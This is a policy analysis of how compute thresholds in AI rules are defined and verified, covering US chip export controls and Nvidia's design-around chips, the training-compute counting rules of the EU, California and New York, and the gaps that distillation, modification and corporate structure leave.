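US export controls on AI chips provide the clearest example of lawful avoidance. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. The main threshold covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Exporters and officials classified products by the same two figures, so inspecting a correctly labelled chip could not reveal a violation if either figure was below its limit.

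Within about a month Nvidia had a new product for Chinese customers, the A800, which had the computing performance of the restricted A100 but a slower interconnect. The H800, based on the H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia sold the chips openly, so officials did not need intelligence or inspections to find out about them.

The Bureau revised the rule in October 2023, a year after issuing it, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the new version dropped interconnect speed, the very parameter that Nvidia had designed around. It used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. As the legal news service Mondaq sets out, the stricter of two tiers covered data-centre chips with either:

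- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The Bureau added it to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as Export Compliance Daily reported. If a company divided a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 600 square millimetres into three equal parts, each part would have a TPP of only 1,600. Its density would still be 8, the same as the whole chip's, so the rule would still cover it.

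A designer could reduce the density by spreading the same performance over a larger chip, but only up to the largest single chip that standard manufacturing equipment can print. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need an area of about 811 square millimetres to get below 5.92 (4,800 ÷ 5.92), which is close to that limit. The revised metric therefore made this form of avoidance expensive without the need for a list of named products.

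The Bureau also tried to learn about avoidance earlier. Exporters of certain chips just below the main threshold had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether they needed a licence, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. However, CSET notes that the wider rule covered many more chips, including powerful gaming chips and data-centre chips that developers do not need for training frontier models.

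Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP was just below 2,400, where part of the lower tier began, but it had very fast memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a trained model. The new metric had closed the gap for interconnect speed but did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect speed.

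In July 2025 the government then said it would grant licences for the H20, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of chips below new limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. This brought memory into the definition, but as part of a decision to permit more exports. These changes were not all repairs to the definition, because the government had also changed its mind about what to restrict.

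### How the conduct came to light

The cases differ in how far the original wording was to blame and in how long it took to respond.

| Case | Type of conduct | What revealed it | Time from discovery to the main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Fraud, with help from lawful avoidance | Inspections after a war | About six years to the Additional Protocol |
| Iran's plant near Qom | Disputed reading | Foreign intelligence and a late declaration | The Board was still pressing Iran nearly 17 years later |
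| Soviet equipment under the CFE Treaty | Disputed reading | Soviet data | Less than seven months |
| Novichok agents | Violation of the ban, with a gap in the lists | An attempted murder | 27 months until the amendment took effect |
| Volkswagen's diesels | Fraud | Road tests by outside researchers | One week from the notice of violation to new US guidance |
| Nvidia's A800 | Lawful avoidance | The company's own sales | About 11 months |

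Only the CFE dispute came to light through the agreement's own procedures, which was possible because the Soviet Union disclosed its position. In the other cases, the evidence came from outside the routine checks. This fits the argument that layers built on one definition cannot reveal what that definition leaves out, but does not prove the argument, because several of the cases involved ordinary concealment and a researcher looking for verification failures will find cases in which the checks failed.

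How quickly a definition can be repaired seems to depend heavily on who has to agree. The US government could change its chip rule and the EPA could issue new guidance without anyone else's consent. The IAEA needed each state's consent to the Additional Protocol, and Iran could still contest a change it had accepted. The CFE dispute ended quickly partly because the treaty had not yet entered into force, so the other signatories could withhold ratification. Parties to an AI agreement would lose that leverage once they ratified it. Developers might also adapt as quickly as Nvidia did, while amendments took as long as those to the nuclear and chemical treaties.

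Like the record of flaws in technical standards, this record of cases omits gaps that nobody discovered, so it cannot show how common they are. Iraq's programme might have stayed hidden for years longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, and the Novichok omission might have attracted little attention without the attack in Salisbury. Lawful avoidance is probably easiest to find when the party responsible has a commercial reason to advertise it, as Nvidia did. A government that found a gap in an AI agreement would have no such reason. The record also omits many successes, since a definition that deters evasion rarely leads to an inquiry or a news story.

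## Which computation counts as training

The agreement in the earlier examples counted only the operations that adjust a model's own weights, so a developer could truthfully leave out the computation used to generate the model's training texts. Lawmakers have already had to decide what counts toward a training total. The European Union (EU) has published detailed guidance, while California dealt with the question in one sentence. Their answers differ enough to change whether a model crosses a threshold.

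### What current rules include

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. Article 51(2) presumes that a model is among the most capable if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, counts computation used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment toward this total. Its examples are pre-training, in which a model learns general skills from a very large body of data; fine-tuning, which continues the training on selected data; and synthetic data generation, in which other software produces data for the model to learn from.

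The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned these examples into a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. If it builds a model from the weights of existing models, it must also count the computation used to train them.

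The developer in the earlier examples would therefore have to count all 1.4 × 10^25 of its operations in the EU, provided that it kept the generated texts private. The Commission has closed that particular gap. But it also lists computation that developers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- training the parent model in distillation;
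- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

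In its April 2025 consultation draft, the European Commission (2025) named reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. The final guidelines do not name this method, although their general rule appears to cover it. The draft also excluded test runs because they came before the main pre-training run, whereas in the final version, whether work counts depends on whether it contributed to the model's capabilities.

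The final guidelines still use "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^25 threshold, it means the cumulative total. For less powerful general-purpose models, which the Act covers starting at a guideline figure of 10^23, it means only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", that is, to changes in the model's weights. The second sense is close to the definition in the hypothetical agreement. An engineer who took the phrase from these guidelines without its context could easily build a monitor that measures the wrong kind of compute.

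Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no amendment to the 10^25 threshold, and the European Commission still used that figure in its answers to companies in April 2026. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

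California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded runs.

The same figure, 10^26, had appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards that figure. The question no longer has legal effect because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

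The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a brief on how to measure training compute in May 2024. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) summarise the brief as counting only end-to-end training and leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of development. They argue that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work, and propose counting nearly everything a project uses.

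| Activity | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | Proposal by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named; weight updates count, and the general rule appears to cover the rest | Counts | Counts, with the same exception |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the developer obtained the data free from an open source |
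| Training a teacher model | Does not count in distillation | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the teacher is another developer's open model |
| Discarded runs | Not named; work that only teaches the staff something does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Inference for users after release | Does not count | Not mentioned | Outside their definition of development |

### One model, four totals

Developers can estimate the computation in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of data. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. To process a token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

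C ≈ 6ND

The Commission gives the same formula for "dense" language models, in which every parameter acts on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N should be the number used. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, setting N to the total would overstate its computation by a factor of ten.

Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

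6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose the developer also used 2 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 4 × 10^24 on runs it discarded. The table applies four counting rules to this project. It assumes that the discarded runs produced only lessons for the developer's staff, that none of the work was solely for safety, and that SB 53 counts only the activities it mentions. Its figures are in units of 10^24 operations.

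| Activity | Pre-training only | SB 53's wording | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Synthetic data | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Discarded runs | – | – | – | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Compared with 10^25 | Below | Above | Above | Above |

The full count is twice the narrow one. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so this model would be far below it on any count. But a project ten times as large would count as 9 × 10^25 operations if only pre-training were included and 1.2 × 10^26 under SB 53's wording, so whether it crossed the threshold would again depend on the definition.

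Suppose an AI agreement sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and counts only pre-training. A second way to estimate computation is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example for an H100 uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a share of 50 per cent. At that rate, pre-training this model would take about 5.1 million chip-hours and the whole project about 10.1 million.

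The chip logs would show a pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 operations and several other jobs under their correct names. The power records would indicate about 10.1 million chip-hours. Analysts would subtract the declared jobs that the agreement doesn't count and arrive at 5.1 million. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the pre-training entries totaled less than 10^25 operations. All three checks would correctly confirm the narrow total, although the chips had performed twice as many operations.

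Comparing the two estimation methods would not help either. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests checking whether hardware-based and parameter-based estimates agree. This could expose a developer that gave a false number of parameters or chip-hours. But if both estimates cover only the pre-training run, they should agree on 9 × 10^24.

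The hardware method can also produce different totals for the same work. Baker and colleagues put an H100's peak speed at about twice the Commission's figure. The chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so chip-hours alone don't show which figure to use. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of number length. An agreement would also need to specify how to count operations on numbers of different lengths, or two layers could convert identical records into totals that differ by a factor of two.

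The margin of error adds further uncertainty. The draft guidelines accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5 per cent, but the final version accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which would let a reviewer see how close the estimate was. A stricter rule could compare the upper end of the developer's range with the threshold.

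### Reinforcement learning and the line between training and inference

Reinforcement learning is a single item in the table, but it consists of two kinds of computation. The model first generates many attempts at a problem, which is ordinary inference. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The hypothetical agreement counted only "operations that adjust that model's own weights", and it is not obvious whether that includes generating the attempts.

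Which computation counts as training can decide whether this model is covered. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns once from every token it generates, generation takes a quarter of the 3 × 10^24 operations. The weight adjustments take the other 2.25 × 10^24, which brings the narrow total for the project to 1.125 × 10^25. If the developer keeps only one generated token in twelve, generation takes four-fifths of the operations and the narrow total falls to 9.6 × 10^24. Both cases use the same amount of computation, but only the first has a narrow total above the threshold. These figures ignore the computation used for scoring.

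The Commission's rule on discarded samples avoids this result for synthetic data because developers must count everything they generated, not just the part they used. Extending the rule to reinforcement learning would fit its general principle. SB 53 names reinforcement learning without separating its two stages, so a regulator could reasonably read it as including both.

The problem is also technical for a verification regime, because some monitors would depend on distinguishing training from inference. Pre-training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange weight adjustments continually. Generating attempts requires much less communication and can run on many small groups of chips, which occasionally receive an updated copy of the model. The resulting network traffic can look much like that from answering customers' questions. Snapshots of the weights, as in Shavit's design, would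 record the adjustments but not how much generation was used to produce them.

A monitor could track how outputs are used instead of looking for traffic patterns. If logs recorded which outputs later became training material, a Verifier could count the computation that produced them toward the new model. This would require the same tracing between jobs as a proof that counts synthetic data.

A company could answer a customer's question and later use the same conversation to improve its model. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, but the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model and expects the provider to monitor the model's total computation throughout its life. Further training after release can therefore count. It is less clear whether the company must go back and count the operations that produced the original answer, since it would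 have performed them for the customer anyway.

### Four techniques that a training total can miss

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, lists four techniques that can preserve or improve a model's capabilities while reducing the training computation that regulators count. It also estimates the effect of each. The Commission's later guidelines cover only some of the four techniques.

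| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2 per cent better performance once it uses 14.4 per cent of the original training compute | Counts |
| Reusing a model, for example through distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The parent's training does not count, but generating private data does |
| Expanding a trained model and continuing its training | 20 to 76 per cent less training compute | The original model's training counts if the new one starts from its weights |
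| Using more inference for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Inference for users does not count |

The first estimate concerns general performance. Fine-tuning can have a larger effect on narrow tasks, and Pistillo and Villalobos show clear improvements in three families of models whose fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the original training compute. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent. The EU has no such minimum for a developer's own model, so a developer that stops at 14 per cent must still count the fine-tuning.

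Distillation remains the largest difference between the EU's approach and a full count. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher and another 6 × 10^24 to generate private data from it and train a smaller model on that data. The EU would put the smaller model's total at 6 × 10^24, because it does not count the teacher's training. The reason is that one teacher may help produce dozens of models, and adding all of the teacher's computation to each could bring weak models under rules meant for the strongest. The teacher would have its own total, but whether the rules apply to it depends on which models and releases they cover.

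The inference estimate is the hardest to fit into a rule. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that 100,000 to a million times more inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. That would be very expensive for millions of users, but may be affordable for a single important problem. When a developer finishes training a model, it also cannot know how much inference its customers will use. A training total therefore doesn't cover everything that someone might later do with the model.

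Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the totals to allow for these savings. For example, a reused model's computation could count as up to ten times the measured figure. The multiplier is hard to choose. A saving of 20 per cent would require multiplying the total by 1.25, and a saving of 76 per cent by about 4.2. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

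### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues would avoid most of these distinctions by starting from all the computation a developer uses on a project. They argue that developers facing a narrow definition will move work into whatever it exempts. They reject three common reasons for excluding computation: that the final model did not, in theory, need the operation, as when a chip multiplies by zero; that the work was separate from the model's own training, like preparing a dataset or training a teacher model; and that it led to a version the developer abandoned. All three kinds of computation can contribute to making a capable model.

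One example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop. Its developer improved it through distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but the figure did not include the cost of training R1. The example shows how much a reported total can depend on where the accounting starts, although it concerns money rather than computing operations and does not show that the company was trying to avoid a threshold.

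Casper and colleagues allow two main exemptions. The first covers open models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others, since their history may be impossible to trace and anyone else could use them. They suggest that resources the developer itself released recently, perhaps within six months before the project began, should still count. Otherwise a developer could publish a partly finished model and leave the earlier computation out of its total. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such exception for the developer's own releases, and adding one would be a fairly simple change to the text.

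The second exemption covers work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from the training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to do less safety work. But a chip certificate cannot show why a company fine-tuned its model, and the same training may make a model both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor can examine.

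Their other principles would let developers use reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable, for instance when they buy answers from another company's model. Developers would have to itemise the total and explain each estimate and exemption. Regulators would set separate triggers for cost and computation and review the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Itemising may be the most useful of these principles for verification. In the worked account, a developer that reported only "9 × 10^24, compliant" would not disclose the other half of its work. If it listed all four items, the other party could see what the definition left out and ask to change it.

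A full count would also be harder to check. Counting the operations in one training run is mainly a measurement problem, but deciding whether a failed experiment contributed to a model requires judgement. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas are unavoidable, such as basic research that a company later uses in several models. Chips and power meters could verify how much computation each project used, but establishing what it was for would require auditors, interviews and internal documents. A government that wanted to enforce its rules using sensors, without human judgement, might prefer the narrow count despite its gaps.

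### Does less computation mean less capability?

These disputes would matter less if developers could lower their training total only by making a weaker model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds partly by arguing that if a developer stays below one by training with less computation, its model will generally be less capable and so less dangerous. They consider training compute the most suitable measure currently available for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can obtain the figure early, and outsiders can verify it.

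Scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and the computation, data and parameters used to build it, give the argument good support. These laws compare models made by similar methods. If the developer in the worked account pre-trained on half as many tokens and changed nothing else, its model would probably be worse.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that methods change. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* quotes her as writing that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that a threshold encourages developers to get below it without necessarily making their models less dangerous.

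Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the central estimate held for two years, a developer could use about 1.25 × 10^24 operations to match a model that had taken 10^25. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as those it was meant to catch, even if every developer counted all its computation honestly.

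Ranking by training compute can also put two leading models in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although it was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the stages after pre-training. The EU threshold would probably have covered both models, so the case does not show that a dangerous model escaped it.

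Heim and Koessler's argument also depends on what the rule counts. In the worked account, limiting the definition to pre-training lowers the total from 1.8 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 operations, but the developer has done the same work, so there is no reason to expect a weaker model. The claim that less computation means less capability therefore supports a broad count better than a narrow one. Even a broad count leaves out inference after release and improvements in method.

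Computation can still serve as a first filter, the role Heim and Koessler give it. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found that around 20 models appeared to have crossed 10^25, few enough for regulators to examine individually. Problems arise when every layer of a verification regime uses this filter as the final test of compliance.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, and can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly. Another study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most capable models by their results on a varied set of benchmarks. That would measure capability more directly, but only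 after a developer had a model to test.

California's legislature considered putting a similar idea into the definition itself. A May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047 covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included models that reached the same capability with less computation, or with computation the rule did not count. The final bill replaced this wording with numerical thresholds for operations and cost, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

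## Which models, developers and releases are covered

Two governments can agree on the number of operations in every job on a cluster and still disagree about whether a rule applies, because that also depends on which model the operations belong to, which company is responsible for it, and what event triggers the duty.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on a "provider", roughly the company that places a model on the European market. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts them on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. The new definition of a covered model copies California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Act takes effect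 on 1 January 2027, and large developers can already register, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Companies constantly adjust finished models, and few regulators would want to treat every adjusted version as a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's abilities or risks. The indicator of such a change is whether the modification used computation "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

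If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the limit is 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider and must notify the Commission, while one that uses 8 × 10^24 does not. A modifier that cannot learn or estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Under that lower limit, the company that used 8 × 10^24 operations would also be a provider.

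The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same extra data takes more computation in a larger model. It accepts that few modifications currently reach a third. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the rule never applies to the original provider, because that company's later work remains part of the same model.

This rule can leave a model above 10^25 operations with nobody responsible for it at that level. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is only 22 per cent of the original, so the second company is not a provider. The first company's total is below the threshold. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* says the 2025 draft would have covered this case by adding the two amounts together. The guidelines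 also don't explain how to treat a chain of modifiers. Three companies could each add 30 per cent of the original computation without any reaching a third.

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. A model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Because the original covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations, this threshold was always less than a third of the original's compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 would have met California's compute threshold but would fall short of the EU's one-third threshold. Fine-tuning with 2 × 10^25 would have fallen short of both.

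The cost condition would have weakened as computing became cheaper. At the speed the Commission uses for an H100, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours. Fine-tuning with that much computing would no longer have been covered once a chip-hour cost less than about 59 cents. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes a similar criticism of the bill's $100 million condition for original models, which only a new statute could have changed.

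New York's definition produces a different gap. A frontier developer is a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25. The resulting model appears to be a frontier model, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because the Act counts later modifications to an earlier model. But neither company has used 10^26 operations, so on this reading the frontier model has no frontier developer. If the second company had added 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it would have been a frontier developer.

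Modification also makes information harder to obtain. The agreement behind the first version of the Act allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident involving a model that an "unaffiliated third party" had modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the terms.

### When several legal entities count as one developer

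New York places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". A laboratory with $5 million in revenue is therefore large if it belongs to a group that earns $600 million, but not if that group holds only a minority stake that gives it no control.

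The Act does not expressly add up affiliates' computation. One subsidiary could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company could continue with another 6 × 10^25, and each would stay below 10^26. New York could reply that its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which seems to fit two companies under the same management. That phrase would be harder to apply to two companies with different owners, because the state would need evidence of a common plan.

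In the EU, a company that commissions a model and markets it is the provider, even if a contractor did all the training. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. If one company does work on behalf of a second, the work counts as the second company's, so the terms of a contract can decide whether the one-third rule applies. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

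Selling a finished model raises a similar problem. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, a buyer that acquired all the intellectual property rights took over the developer's duties. The amended definition has no such clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A buyer that did no training therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although the Act requires a new disclosure statement when a model changes owners.

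### Models used only inside a company

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could therefore keep a powerful model for its own research and have no duties under this part of the Act.

The Commission's guidelines narrow the exclusion by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model to decide European customers' insurance claims would be covered. A company whose unreleased model only helps its staff design the next model probably would not be, though that use could matter a great deal to a government worried about a rival's progress. If an unreleased model writes code for a chatbot that the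 company sells, the company and the Commission could disagree about whether that use is essential to the product.

Coverage also depends on a company's plans. The Commission expects developers that intend to market a model to give notice before training ends if they can foresee that it will cross 10^25. A developer could truthfully say it has no such intention and change its mind a year later.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Under the amended Act, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and separate provisions cover internal use. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic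 risk from internal use, normally every three months.

This duty therefore applies to a large developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but does not release it. Developers below the revenue limit are exempt, although they must still report critical safety incidents. For an AI agreement, New York's approach has the advantage that coverage starts with an event that chips can record, rather than on a release date that the company chooses.

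### Models distilled from a covered model

The first RAISE Act covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if its final training run cost more than $5 million. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distills it into a smaller student with 2 × 10^25. On H100 chips, at the same speed as before, training the student would take about 11 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $22 million, so the student would be covered. A student trained with a tenth as much computation would cost about $2.2 million and would not be covered.

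The amended Act removed the distillation clause and the cost conditions. It still covers the teacher model, but it no longer covers either student model unless the state can attribute enough other computation to them to reach 10^26 operations.

The deleted clause was narrower than it looked. Duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, so a newcomer that spent $22 million copying another company's model would have had no duties. The clause also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output, and only student models smaller than their teachers. The teacher itself had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a copy of a copy would not have counted.

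The EU guidelines leave the teacher's operations out of the student's total, but they do not settle whether the student is a separate model. The Commission mentions distillation as one technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a provider uses 6 × 10^24 operations to distil its own covered model, the student could be a new model below the threshold or another version of the covered one. A rival that bought the same teacher's answers and trained a student on them would have a much stronger claim to have made a separate model.

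### What the checks would report

A certificate can prove that a particular file passed a safety test. It usually identifies the model by a hash of its weights, so anyone can compare hashes to confirm that a company is using the tested file. The certificate cannot show whether the file is a covered model, because that depends on facts outside the file, such as who trained it and whether anyone has released it.

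The same legal model can also have many hashes. If the original provider stores the weights with fewer digits, the file and its hash change, but the EU still regards the result as the same model. Conversely, a file can become a covered model without any change to its hash if its owner puts it on the market.

The table shows what accurate checks could contribute to each decision.

| Decision | Chip records | Inspectors | Certificates |
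|---|---|---|---|
| Is a modified model new? | Operations used for the modification, and for the original if its logs survive | Who did the work and on whose behalf | Hashes of the files before and after |
| Are two companies one developer? | Which cluster ran each job | Ownership, contracts and evidence of a joint plan | Which company signed for each file |
| Does internal use count? | When the model ran and how much computation it used | Who used the outputs and for what | Which file produced the outputs |
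| Is a distilled model covered? | One job that generated text and another that trained the student | Whether the text came from the teacher | Which data the training used, if the certificate records it |

Inspectors come closest to an answer because they can ask about control and purpose. But even they might find only that an unrelated company had modified a model by 22 per cent, which is not enough under the EU's indicator.

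### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A student model distilled with 6 × 10^24 operations could therefore come under the stricter duties if it performed as well as the leading models.

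A designated provider's duties start only when it learns of the decision. But a provider that crosses 10^25 and fails to notify the Commission has these duties from the moment it meets the condition. A designated provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission must also know that a model deserves attention, which is easiest when the model is public and outsiders can test it, and hardest when it is internal and its developer had no duty to report it. An international agreement would also have to settle who designates models. If the Prover could veto a designation, the power to designate would be of little use against it, but few governments would let a rival designate their models unilaterally.

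### Placing duties on companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, using a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would also base obligations on a developer's size, as Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes. New York combines the two approaches by considering a company's revenue only if it has trained a frontier model.

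A rule of this kind can apply to everything a covered company develops. Inspectors would not need to decide whether a fine-tuned model was new, whether a student model was separate from its teacher, or whether internal use counted as a release. But the company's boundaries would matter much more, and inspectors can learn little about ownership from chip records.

A small company can make a dangerous model, so any trigger designed for the largest developers could miss the newcomer that spends $22 million on distillation. The same trigger might cover a big company that has only modest models. A test based on spending would cover a laboratory that had spent billions of dollars of investors' money but sold nothing, which a test based on revenue would miss. Neither test is well suited to a government laboratory, and New York's definition of a person includes only nongovernmental organisations.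 An AI agreement could cover government laboratories by making each state answerable for all work under its control.

Using both triggers, where either is enough to start a duty, seems better than choosing one. The agreement would then miss only small developers whose models also had low training totals. The newcomer would be among them, so the agreement would still need something like designation.

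### The cost of a low threshold

Lowering the threshold would cover some of the models these definitions miss. If New York used the EU's figure of 10^25, it would cover the student model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations without a rule on distillation. But regulators would have many more models to examine.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. About 20 had crossed 10^25 by the end of 2024. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models, and possibly another 126, at the EU's lower figure of 10^23.

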